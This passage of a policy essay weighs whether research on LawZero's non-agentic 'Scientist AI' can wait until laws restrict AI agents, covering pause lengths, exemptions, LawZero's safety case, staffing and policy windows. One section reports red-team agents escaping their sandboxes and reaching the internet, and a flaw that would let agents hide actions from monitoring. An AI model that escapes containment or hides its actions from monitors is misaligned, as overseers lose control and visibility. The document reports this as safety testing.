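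Voluntary pauses are also weak evidence about statutes because the company sets the terms. It will usually stop something it can do without for a while, and it can resume as soon as it decides that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI made that decision itself, and it admits that future models may find other gaps. A statute can bind a company that disagrees, and it removes the worry that competitors will use the time to get ahead. So OpenAI's 11-day pause doesn't show that a legal pause would be short.

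But these durations matter if non-agentic research is partly a hedge against voluntary restrictions. Nobody could develop a non-agentic alternative in 11 days or six weeks. The best answer for those who would defer the research is that nobody would need an alternative that soon, because a company that expects to have its agents back within weeks won't switch to something else. This seems right for a single pause. It would be less convincing if companies paused repeatedly, or if one pause turned out to be permanent, because researchers would already have lost the time they spent waiting.

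### When other countries carry on

A legal pause in one country may last for years and still delay dangerous AI by only a few months. Suppose that American developers would build the feared system first, that foreign developers are some time behind, and that the United States pauses. The foreign developers will get there first if the pause is longer than their lag. If they keep working at their previous speed,

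delay to the first dangerous system = the shorter of (length of the pause) and (foreign lag)

With a three-year pause and a lag of nine months, the delay is nine months. A research programme that takes four years would then miss its deadline by more than three years, though it would have met the deadline under a long enough global pause.

The lag could grow or shrink. Foreign developers learn from American models and many of them buy American chips, so a pause might slow them too. The Act would also make it US policy to use export controls and allied coordination to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, which could lengthen the lag. But researchers who lost their jobs in the United States might move abroad and shorten it. In a speech quoted by Roll Call, President Trump said that the United States is ahead of China "by a lot", which he meant as a reason to keep racing. If he is right, a pause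 in the United States alone would gain more time than its critics expect.

An international agreement would remove the limit that the lag imposes, at least among the countries that joined and complied. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one, and the Act would require the new department to work with the State Department toward one. According to Casar, some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. If their objection prevails, the choice will be between an international restriction and none. This would strengthen the deferral objection, because an international restriction is the kind most likely to delay AI progress by years.

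Progress that accumulates during a pause also shortens the delay. A compute threshold leaves people free to improve algorithms, and the research group LawAI warns that such thresholds can become obsolete as algorithms and hardware get more efficient. Its other reasons are distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, and the growing use of extra computation when a model answers questions rather than when it trains. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. After three years, a run just under 10^25 operations would achieve what now takes 27 times as much. The Act's yearly adjustment could counteract this if the department lowered the threshold quickly enough. Otherwise, developers could make part of the progress that the pause was meant to prevent, and more of it as soon as the pause ended.

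These gains would also help non-agentic research, since its developers could use the same algorithms. Whether that makes up for the shorter delay depends on how much of their work needs large models.

### What a year of restriction is worth

Premise 2 compares the time gained by restricting agents with the time the research takes. A restriction can also slow the research, because agents now do part of the work of AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic rated its own work using its own models, so these figures are only a rough guide. In August it also reported on automated alignment researchers, so agents' research isn't limited to making models more capable.

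A restriction that slows all AI research equally gives non-agentic AI no advantage. Suppose the feared agents are two years away and a non-agentic alternative is three years away. At half speed, they would take four and six years, so the alternative would arrive two years after the agents instead of one. To give the alternative an advantage, a restriction must slow the development of agents more than it slows non-agentic research, or stop the development of agents outright.

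Even halting work on the feared system may not let a non-agentic alternative arrive first if non-agentic research also slows a lot. Suppose a law halts work on the feared system for three years, so that it arrives in five years instead of two. A non-agentic alternative that takes three years would be ready two years earlier. But if its researchers lose their agents and work at half their previous speed, the alternative takes six years and arrives a year after the feared system.

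The possible loss can be put in terms of the share of work that agents take over. If people would need a certain time to do a project alone, and agents do a fraction f of that work almost instantly, then the project takes 1 − f of the time. Taking the agents away again gives

time without agents = (time with agents) ÷ (1 − f)

The earlier timetable has a delay of six years and an alternative that takes four. If those four years assume that agents save 26% of the time, researchers without agents will need 4 ÷ 0.74, or about 5.4 years. They will still finish in time, but with about 0.6 years to spare instead of two. If the estimate instead assumes that agents will save more than a third of the time by 2030, the programme will take more than six years without them.

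This use of Anthropic's figure probably overstates how much time agents save. Agents that lead 26% of the work don't necessarily save 26% of the time, because people still have to supervise it. Work at a large AI company may also suit agents better than the early stages of an unproven design. A planner who based the four-year estimate on how fast people work without agents doesn't need to adjust it for a ban, but one who assumed help from agents would underestimate the lead time if they were banned.

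The kind of restriction also matters here. A pause on training like the Act's would leave researchers the agents that companies had already released, so they would miss only the improvements. Given how quickly Anthropic's figure rose in six months, those improvements could be large. But the Act would do more than pause training. Casar told reporters that it is meant to stop "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The press release says that it would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. Because a non-agentic system is also new AI, researchers might have to build it without the agents best able to help them, depending on how the department read that provision.

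### Exempting safety research

A law could exempt safety research, so that researchers working on a non-agentic alternative could still use agents and large training runs while companies building stronger agents could not. The restriction would then slow work on stronger agents much more than research on non-agentic AI, which would make premise 1 as favourable as possible to deferring that research.

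Exemptions of this kind have precedents. The American pause on virus research allowed exceptions where the head of a funding agency judged a project urgently necessary for public health or national security, and some projects resumed under them. In practice, OpenAI made a similar exception during its September pause, when it stopped most work on its best models but still used agents for research on how to contain agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments while it strengthened its defences. The agents found flaws that nobody had known about, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training.

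The same exercise shows why a legislator might refuse. Some of the agents escaped from their sandboxes (the isolated environments they ran in), moved between systems and reached the live internet. In a separate review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. An agent working on safety can escape in the same way as one working on a product. If the public wants agents restricted because of what they did inside a laboratory, an exemption for laboratories will be hard to defend.

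Safety research is also hard to separate from other AI research here, because a model good enough for a useful Scientist AI could become the core of a strong agent. Any company could describe its next base model as the start of a non-agentic system, so a regulator would have to check what the company was building and control who could use it afterwards. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need government authorisation to develop advanced models under the Act, which would give the department a way to make such distinctions. But the pause would cover everyone until the department existed and had rules to apply.

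A narrower exemption might work better. It could let approved teams use only agents that were on sale before the restriction, without internet access, and train large models only on computers that an inspector could monitor. OpenAI's experience suggests that the ban on internet access would do little to hinder them. Such an exemption would preserve most of the help that researchers have today, but not later improvements. Nobody has promised even this much, so a funder who plans to start after a restriction has to allow for the possibility that researchers will have no agents, and perhaps no large training runs until the rules are written.

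## How long research on a non-agentic alternative takes

Premise 2 is true only if people can build a non-agentic alternative in the time a restriction gains. That time might be nine months if the United States pauses alone and foreign developers are close behind, or several years under a strong international agreement. Nobody has built a general-purpose system of this kind, so the best evidence about how long it would take comes from LawZero's plans and comparable work in other fields.

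### LawZero's timetable

Bengio and his co-authors proposed Scientist AI in February 2025, and LawZero opened that June. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models first, then try to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading systems. LawZero reportedly allowed 18 to 24 months for the demonstration, which would end it between December 2026 and June 2027, but set no date for the full-size version.

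Bengio's later estimates are looser. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, quotes him in January 2026 as increasingly confident that the work "can be done in a reasonable number of years". In April he told 80,000 Hours that it wouldn't take a decade, because Scientist AI can use the same kinds of neural network and the same raw text as today's models. Only the training objective and data format have to change. He expected the next year or two to be mostly engineering. The first products would be both software to convert text into the new format and a small guardrail, perhaps made by fine-tuning an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). A version that acts as an agent "might take more years than months".

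By then LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy. Bengio expected governments to bring the total into the hundreds of millions, which he thought would pay for a proof of concept. He said training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. The C$300 million from Canada and Germany is in line with what he expected, but it doesn't cover full-scale training.

The extra years needed for the agentic version don't count towards the hedge's lead time, because the hedge doesn't require that version and a restriction might forbid it. The hedge requires a large predictor that can take over some of the work agents were doing. LawZero plans to build an agent after its guardrail, rather than going straight to such a predictor. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail needs less computing power than a general system because it specialises in predicting harm. If he is right,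 guardrail research will contribute less to the predictor than it would if the guardrail had to match the agent in everything, and more of the predictor's development will need separate funding.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Bengio told CBS News that he now expects trouble sooner and that LawZero has shifted its research towards shorter-term goals (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). This makes sense for someone worried about the agents that companies are running now. But it gives LawZero, the team best placed to do the slow work on a replacement, a reason to put that work off.

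### What the safety case claims

LawZero released its formal safety case for the predictor in July 2026. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals, provided that the predictor gains nothing from the effects of its answers, a condition they call consequence invariance. Developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset, as in the earlier design, and may not choose between versions based on what happens after they release its answers. If they released several versions and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often, they would favour any version that made its forecasts come true by influencing readers. The predictor may still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers.

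The main theorem sets an upper limit on the risk:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

A predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers, even with a guardrail checking each one, raises the risk of some specified harm by more than the designers allow. All the predictors that training could start from can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

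The theorem takes a few lines to prove once C and R are defined, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 risky messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this number is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The number would be far too low if the errors had a common cause. For example, if one predictor in 1,000 in some group had a blind spot that produced all 10,000 errors, R would be at least one in 1,000.

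Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in the training points towards the dangerous predictors. Nobody has measured either number, and they accept that nobody can compute them directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

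No one has yet publicly tested any of this on a trained system. Bengio and colleagues specify what each part of the system must do, but give no finished algorithm and report no experiments. LawZero's accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), proposes experiments but gives no results. The one finding Bengio mentioned in April was about how to measure success. LawZero wants to show that its training makes models more honest without making them less capable. But most of the open-weight models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had tuned them too closely to those benchmarks. LawZero therefore needs a better way to measure capability before it can interpret its results.

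LawZero mainly published theory in its first year. This provides almost no evidence of how long the experiments will take, though it doesn't count against the design.

### The steps that remain

LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. One trains models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compares them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other fine-tunes a larger existing model, which is cheaper and gives a more capable system but loses the mathematical guarantee.

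The lead time for a non-agentic alternative depends on what a restriction requires. If regulators allow any system that only answers questions, a fine-tuned model might be enough. If they want strong assurance that the system has no hidden goals, developers may have to train a large model from scratch, which takes longer and costs far more.

The table breaks the longer route into steps. The durations are guesses, chosen so that the steps take four years in total at the ordinary pace, as assumed in earlier examples. The last column covers the case where a new rule has made money and chips plentiful.

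| Step | What it produces | What it has to wait for | Months at an ordinary pace | Months with ample money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and training method | A way to train a network towards the Bayesian answer | Nothing | 12 | 10 |
| Data conversion | Text rewritten as records of who claimed what | Nothing (it runs alongside the first step) | 0 extra | 0 extra |
| Small models | Evidence that the method improves honesty without losing capability | The training method and some converted data | 9 | 6 |
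| Scaling | A predictor close in size to the leading models | Good results from small models | 12 | 8 |
| Evaluation | Tests of the large model's honesty and accuracy | The large model | 6 | 4 |
| Integration | Versions that laboratories and companies can use | A model that has passed its tests | 9 | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **48** | **32** |

Apart from data conversion, the steps have to be done in order, but some contain more serial work than others. Developing the training method is the most serial (it has what Ord calls serial depth), because researchers decide what to try next based on what has just failed. Ten teams can try ten ideas at once, but none can learn from an experiment before it finishes. Data conversion is the least serial. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers can decide how to label a whole database at once, without checking each statement in it, so more computers would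 speed up the conversion almost in proportion.

Money speeds up integration the most, because many industries can adapt a finished system at the same time. It helps less with scaling, because although more chips shorten each training run, developers usually train models of increasing size one after another to find problems before the most expensive run. Evaluators can design tests early but can't run them until the model exists.

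By these guesses, ample funding would shorten the lead time by a third. Finishing the training method and the small models before a restriction would shorten it more, leaving 16 months of well-funded work afterward. LawZero's government funding might cover these early steps, but scaling would cost billions.

### If the design doesn't work

All of this assumes that the design works. Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarises two criticisms in his introduction to the interview. One is that the approach would be less sound in practice than on paper. The other is that the leading models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. The first criticism applies whether or not agents are restricted, but restrictions would weaken the second, because the systems that Scientist AI has to catch up with would improve more slowly or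 not at all.

The predictor may work poorly on psychology or politics, because nearly all of the verified facts in its training data will concern mathematics, computer programs and science. On other subjects, it will mostly have records of what people said. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin could imagine this going well or "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that the predictor would fail by being unsure, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be safe for a guardrail, which would block the action. But a company that can no longer use agents won't get much use from a system that is unsure about most business questions. Bengio and colleagues treat success on these subjects as an assumption that experiments still have to check.

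Wiblin also worried that Scientist AI would know a lot but be bad at practical tasks, as language models were until developers gave them much more training. Bengio proposed training it on records of what agents did and what happened next. Developers would collect fewer such records after a restriction, which is some reason to start the research before then.

Doubts about the design are a reason to test it early, but they also lower the test's expected return. Suppose the design has a 30% chance of working, a test on small models costs $50 million, and scaling costs $2 billion. A funder who tests first and scales only if the test succeeds spends an average of $50 million + 0.3 × $2 billion = $650 million. Without the test, the funder would spend the full $2 billion with a 70% chance of failure. Testing saves money whether it happens before or after a restriction begins, but only an early test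 keeps a failed design from using up 16 months of the restriction.

The same 30% chance of success also makes a plan to have the system ready worth less than a third of what it would be if success were certain. At a 2% chance, even the $50 million test might be a worse use of money than other research. So someone who gives the design a moderate chance should want to test it early, whereas someone who thinks it is nearly hopeless should fund neither the test nor the system. The test would also be imperfect, because a method that works on small models can fail on large ones.

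### A vaccine component designed before the pandemic

The COVID-19 vaccines are an example of how early research done slowly and emergency money can work together. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein, which changes shape in the process. A vaccine should generally show the immune system the shape from before the change, but spikes made in a laboratory tend to flip into the shape from after it.

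In 2013 a team at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that included Jason McLellan and Barney Graham solved a similar problem for RSV, a common respiratory virus. MERS, a deadly coronavirus first identified in 2012, gave them a reason to try the same approach on coronaviruses. With colleagues at Dartmouth and the Scripps Research Institute, they found that replacing two neighbouring amino acids in the MERS spike with proline, a rigid one, held the spike in its earlier shape. They applied for a patent in October 2016 and published the design in August 2017. The same change worked on the spikes of other coronaviruses, including the one that causes SARS.

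Chinese scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020 (11 January in China). By 13 January, NIH and Moderna had settled on the sequence for their vaccine, including the two prolines. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Pfizer and BioNTech also used the two prolines in their vaccine, which Britain authorised on 2 December.

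Moderna's vaccine therefore drew on a spike design from earlier research and on years of work on messenger RNA and the fatty particles that carry it into cells. Emergency funding paid for most of the work that followed. By late July 2020 the US government had committed up to $955 million to developing the vaccine, and in August it agreed to pay about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. This allowed Moderna to run a 30,000-person trial and to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Money couldn't shorten the four weeks between the two injections, or the two months for which regulators wanted at least half of the volunteers to be followed afterwards.

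The early design mattered, but the world would have had vaccines without it. AstraZeneca's vaccine didn't use the two prolines, and Britain authorised it on 30 December 2020, four weeks after Pfizer's. It depended on different early work, including a MERS vaccine of the same type that Oxford researchers had begun testing in people in 2018. Emergency research could also be quick. McLellan's laboratory tested about 100 further changes to the spike and in July 2020 published a version with six prolines, which was more stable and easier to produce. This supports deferral, because a few months of urgent work improved on a design that had taken years. But the laboratory built on that earlier design, and the new version came too late for the first vaccines.

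The training method for non-agentic AI is like the spike protein design for COVID-19 vaccines. The method is slow but fairly cheap to develop, and every later step depends on it. A late start would probably go worse for AI than it would have for the vaccines, because nobody has yet shown that a large Scientist AI works. In 2020, vaccine makers already knew that vaccines work in general, and regulators knew how to test them.

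### What money can speed up

People who favour deferral can reply that a rule against agents would bring in money and computing power, which would shorten every step that can be done in parallel. Much of what Bengio says supports this. He told 80,000 Hours that building Scientist AI mostly requires the right resources for training. He thinks that AI companies have the money to try it but are too busy competing to pay attention, and that regulation or liability could make investing in it profitable even in the short term. If governments took agents off the market, AI companies would have idle chips, engineers with less to do and a strong reason to look for a substitute, as chemical companies had when governments moved to restrict CFCs. Later researchers would also have better general methods, since Bengio expects advances such as continual learning (adding new knowledge to a trained model)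 to carry over to Scientist AI.

This reply is right about the expensive steps if the companies can find the researchers. But by the table's guesses, it still leaves 32 months of work. If a global halt lasted three years, a team that started on the first day would finish with four months to spare, and one failed training method could use those up. A team that had already finished the first steps would have 20 months to spare. If only the United States stopped and the delay was nine months, neither team would finish in time.

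A law like the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would change this comparison, because large training runs would have to wait for the new department's rules. If the rules took 30 months, a team that started when the law passed could spend 16 months on theory and small models, then wait 14 months for permission to scale. A team that had already done that work would wait the full 30 months. Both would finish 46 months after the law passed, so the cheap early research would have saved no time unless its results persuaded the department to act sooner. Releasing a large system before the law passed would avoid the wait, but would require spending billions of dollars on a hedge instead of tens or hundreds of millions.

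## Where the researchers would come from

The estimate that ample money could cut the lead time from 48 months to 32 assumed there would be people to hire. Few people work on non-agentic AI today. LawZero (2026) put its research team at about 25 in June 2026, up from just over 15 at its launch a year earlier. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Patriquin (2026) reported that it had roughly 40 staff in July, including managers and other employees.

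Nobody has published a count of people doing similar work elsewhere. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on proving that an AI system's actions are safe within a mathematical model of the world. University groups study parts of the problem, such as approximate Bayesian inference, without trying to build a general predictor. A generous guess is that 100 people worldwide work mainly on something like Scientist AI.

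*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the wider field of technical AI safety had about 600 full-time workers in 2025 and was growing by 21% a year. At that rate, it would have about 730 in 2026. The count relies on organisations' team pages, LinkedIn and the author's judgement, and one commenter suggested the true figure might be 50% higher or even double. LawZero's researchers are therefore about 2% or 3% of the field. Another commenter quoted an estimate that OpenAI alone has about 3,000 employees, so a large programme would have to recruit mainly from AI companies.

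LawZero wants to have about 70 researchers by the end of 2026. That means hiring 45 people in six months, after adding about ten in the previous year, and it now has government money to help pay for them. If it meets the target and the new people soon do useful work, that will be good evidence for the deferral objection, because it will show that money can enlarge the field quickly.

### How long training takes

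Training new researchers from the start is too slow for a crash programme. The table gives rough durations for an American doctorate in machine learning.

| Stage | Typical time | How a programme might shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Applying and waiting to start | 9–12 months | Recruit students who have already enrolled |
| Taking courses and choosing a topic | 1–2 years | Offer a list of open problems |
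| Doctoral research | 3–4 years | Hire students before they finish |
| Gaining enough experience to supervise others | 2–3 years | Let recent graduates lead small projects |
| **Total** | **About 7–10 years** | |

European doctorates are often shorter, and AI companies give responsibility to some people who have no doctorate. Biomedicine is much slower. Scientists winning their first standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were on average 42.9 years old in 2005, up from 35.2 in 1970, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For* in Issues in Science and Technology.

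Suppose, as in the earlier timetable, that a restriction begins in January 2030 and a non-agentic alternative takes four years to build. Students who apply after the restriction would start their doctorates in autumn 2030 at the earliest and finish in late 2034 or after, too late to help. Students who start in autumn 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033, in time to do research but not to supervise it. Funding doctorates now would therefore produce few supervisors for a restriction in 2030 and none for one in 2028. A funder who wants more supervisors in time would have to persuade experienced researchers to change subject.

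### What sudden money buys

When researchers are scarce, part of any extra money goes into higher pay. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used wage data from the US Current Population Survey and found that government research spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in fields tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well such spending works may therefore be 30 to 50% too high. A programme credited with 100 units of research might have produced only 67 to 77.

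Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that Goolsbee's data ran from 1968 to 1994 and that civil, mining and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not get the pay rises. This makes it less likely that Goolsbee was just measuring a general rise in engineers' pay. The article says that most of the money went into higher salaries, but Goolsbee claims only, in his own summary, that "a significant fraction" of the increase did.

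How much this matters depends on how readily people respond to better pay. If a 1% rise in pay attracts e% more researchers, then

number of researchers = (previous number) × (growth in payroll)^(e ÷ (1 + e))

If e is 0.5, doubling the payroll raises pay by 59% and the number of researchers by 26%. If e is 4, pay rises by 15% and the number of researchers by 74%.

Non-agentic AI is probably closer to the second case. Goolsbee studied national spending on whole professions, whose members take years to train. A field of 100 people can double by recruiting 100 from the thousands who already work on other kinds of AI. His result may even favour waiting, because a funder who hires today has to compete with AI companies at the height of a boom. If a restriction cut researchers' pay by a third, a funder could hire 50% more people for the same money.

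The NIH provides better evidence about organising a sudden expansion. Its budget grew from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a 66% increase after adjusting for rising research costs. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) compared staffing, grants and publications before, during and after the increase. The number of postdocs (researchers with a recent doctorate working under someone senior) rose rapidly, while the number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories, barely changed. Much of the increase in postdocs came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also trained abroad. So the NIH could find junior researchers much faster than it could add people to direct them.

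Freeman and Van Reenen found little clear evidence that the extra money increased scientific output. American laboratories published steadily more biomedical papers, but the growth didn't speed up much. In an earlier study they cite, scientists who had narrowly won an NIH grant published only slightly more than those who had narrowly missed one. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and that counts of papers don't measure quality. Still, they think a slower increase would probably have achieved more.

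Their explanation is that disruption grows faster than the rate of expansion, so opening five laboratories at once causes more than five times the trouble of opening one. In a common version of this model, disruption is proportional to the square of the number added each year. If a programme needs 100 more people, hiring them all in one year causes 100² = 10,000 units of disruption, while hiring 25 a year for four years causes 4 × 25² = 2,500.

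For a hedge, though, the disruption of hiring later occurs only if the restriction happens. If its probability is 20%, waiting has an expected disruption of 2,000 units, compared with 2,500 for hiring everyone early. Hiring 25 people early and the other 75 in one year after a restriction has a lower expected disruption than either, at 25² + 0.2 × 75² = 1,750. These figures leave out the early salaries, which favour waiting, and the time lost by starting late, which favours hiring early. On disruption alone, hiring 25 people early is better in this example than waiting to hire anyone whenever the probability of a restriction is above about one in seven.

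The doubling also left many new researchers without good prospects. When the budget stopped growing, first-time applicants' success rate for the main type of grant fell from 20.5% in 2003 to 14.7% in 2006. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) found that increased spending led people to spend longer as postdocs. A crash programme on non-agentic AI could end the same way if governments lifted the restriction after two years. Good researchers would know this, and some would refuse to join without a promise of longer funding.

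Romer, in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, criticised US policy for subsidising companies' demand for scientists without checking whether universities could train more of them. It would be a similar mistake to set aside $1 billion for use after a restriction without finding out who could direct the work.

### The researchers a restriction would free

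People who favour deferral can reply that most of the researchers needed already know how to train large models but are building agents, and a restriction could end that work. If 5% of a company's 3,000 employees moved to non-agentic AI, those 150 people would be six times the size of LawZero's research team in June. The number of researchers could grow by that much within months, without anyone starting a doctorate.

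Many of the skills that AI company staff have would carry over to research on non-agentic AI. LawZero is recruiting machine-learning scientists, developers, evaluators and mathematicians, and AI companies employ plenty of people in the first three groups. The table lists the main kinds of work and the people who might be available for each.

| Work | Who could do it | What they would have to learn |
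|---|---|---|
| Theory and training method | Specialists in Bayesian inference, some mathematicians | How the theory applies to very large networks |
| Data conversion | Engineers who prepare training data | How to record who claimed what |
| Training runs | Engineers who train today's models | A new training objective for familiar networks |
| Evaluation | Teams that test models at companies and institutes | How to test probabilities as well as completed tasks |
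| Integration | Product engineers, specialists in each industry | What the predictor can and can't answer |

People who build agents would also be useful for the software around the predictor. In the design LawZero describes, separate, auditable code handles any searching or tool use.

Specialists in reinforcement learning, which is central to training agents, are probably the poorest fit. They know some mathematics that also helps with approximate inference, but they are used to rewarding a model for the results of its actions, which the safety argument for Scientist AI rules out. New staff could learn this rule in a day, but they would need longer to learn to spot all the ways an ordinary engineering decision might violate it.

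It's less certain that these researchers would move to non-agentic AI. Limits on release or internet access would let them keep training agents, and a compute threshold that covered every design would also stop them from training a large predictor. Taking agents off the market for years would free the most researchers, because companies would lose the revenue that pays them. The reply is therefore strongest for long restrictions aimed at agents.

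Even then, a company might keep its staff and wait. It would make sense to retain an idle researcher as long as

(expected length of the restriction) × (annual cost of the researcher) < (cost of replacing them later)

If a researcher costs $1 million a year and replacing them would cost $1.5 million, the company would wait up to 18 months before letting them go. Staff might wait too, especially if they would lose company shares by leaving. Those who did leave could join companies abroad or work on other kinds of AI.

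The tightening of NIH budgets suggests that established researchers don't change direction quickly. Between 2003 and 2006, the number of main grants awarded to previously funded scientists fell from 5,730 to 4,677, but their applications rose from 16,325 to 19,822. Freeman and Van Reenen explain that scientists applied more often because their chances had fallen, though they expect some to give up eventually. A legal ban would probably move people faster than the budget cuts did, because engineers couldn't continue work that had become illegal, while scientists facing tougher competition could still hope to win a grant.

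Companies could also redeploy their own staff. A company that assigned 100 people to build a predictor it could legally sell would already have managers, computers and a payroll, and nobody would have to change employer. Staffing the project could then take only a few weeks, though the team would still have to decide what to build.

### Why a few supervisors make a difference

Patriquin reports that Bengio began working on what became LawZero in spring 2024. His team published its safety case in July 2026. So even a group led by one of the most experienced people in machine learning needed about two years to get this far, though it was small and had to raise money. Many of its researchers have ties to Mila, the Montréal institute that Bengio founded, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero therefore started with people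 who already knew one another's work, which a hastily assembled team wouldn't have.

The wider AI safety field is already short of supervisors. Fellowships may train 2,000 or more people in 2026, but organisations struggle to find experienced researchers to guide these trainees, so they mostly hire people who can work alone. A restriction on autonomous agents would bring in newcomers with more experience, who would need less guidance but would still need someone to tell them which approaches had failed.

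Suppose that each supervisor can direct four newcomers and that a newcomer needs a year to become a supervisor. Ten supervisors then make a programme of 50 people in the first year and 250 in the second. Two supervisors reach 10, 50 and 250, one year later at each size. In general,

time saved = (time to become a supervisor) × log(size of larger core ÷ size of smaller core) ÷ log(1 + newcomers per supervisor)

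Expanding the core from two supervisors to ten saves a year, which is a large part of a 32-month programme. Expanding it from ten to 50 also saves a year, but takes 40 more people instead of eight, so each added supervisor saves less time. If experienced engineers need only three months to become supervisors, each expansion saves only three months.

By this reckoning, the first dozen supervisors are worth far more to the hedge than the next hundred researchers. They are also fairly cheap. Bengio estimated that LawZero's first $30 million would last about 18 months, or $20 million a year (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The supervisors' training would have to start before a restriction, but most of the engineers, evaluators and industry specialists could come afterwards.

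LawZero already supplies much of the core, so another funder would gain less by adding to it. Doubling the number of supervisors would save about five months under the one-year assumption. Making LawZero's knowledge easier for others to use may be a better investment. Shared code for data conversion and small training runs would let a redeployed team start experiments in its first weeks, and a list of open problems and failed attempts would keep the team from repeating those attempts. A funder could also pay a few engineers from AI companies to spend several months at LawZero and then return to their jobs. If their employers later had to stop building agents, those engineers could direct colleagues whom LawZero would not have had time to train.

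## Political attention after an AI incident, and what is ready for it

Research that begins late could lose the chance to influence the rules, even though it loses nothing important according to premise 3. In a few weeks of alarm after an incident, legislators may decide what a restriction allows, and the extra years it gives researchers would come only afterwards. Researchers could then finish a non-agentic alternative long before the feared systems arrive, but too late to inform the debate over the rules.

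Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a limited period, often after an incident, when politicians can adopt a rule they couldn't adopt before.

### Why proposals come before the crisis

The idea comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984; updated edition, 2013). Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop more or less separately. Problems gain and lose attention, often because of a crisis or a new statistic. Academics, officials and interest groups circulate and revise proposals for years. Politics includes elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A major rule passes when all three coincide, usually because someone who has long promoted a proposal presents it as the answer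 to a problem that has suddenly drawn wide attention.

Politicians rarely have time to notice a problem, ask experts for options and then choose the best one, although people usually imagine that order. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention tends to move to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, and that most windows of opportunity close before anyone uses them. They add that attention may last only if politicians know that a solution already exists. A ready proposal could therefore help to keep a window open.

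Kingdon called the slow revision of proposals "softening". Specialists ask whether a proposal would work, whether it fits their values, and whether the public and elected politicians would accept it at a tolerable cost. For a proposal based on non-agentic AI, the hardest thing to show would be that it works, because nobody has yet built a large Scientist AI.

But a proposal doesn't always need a finished product behind it. One proposal might be a clause that exempts AI systems that don't act on the world. A lawyer could draft that in a week, so nobody needs to start research early for it. A proposal for a government-funded research programme would need a plan and people to carry it out. Only a rule that told companies to replace their agents with non-agentic systems would need a working alternative, or good evidence that one was close. Someone can therefore accept everything Kingdon says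 about preparing early and still put off most of the work.

His account is also hard to test. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 studies that applied it between 2000 and 2014, in at least 65 countries, but they say few go into much depth. They also question whether anyone can measure the account's main elements precisely. After a law passes, an observer can always say that a window was open and can usually find an earlier draft of the law.

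### Which events change policy

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as events that can draw attention to a problem. Birkland defined a "potential focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, harms a particular place or group or reveals that such harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He called these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

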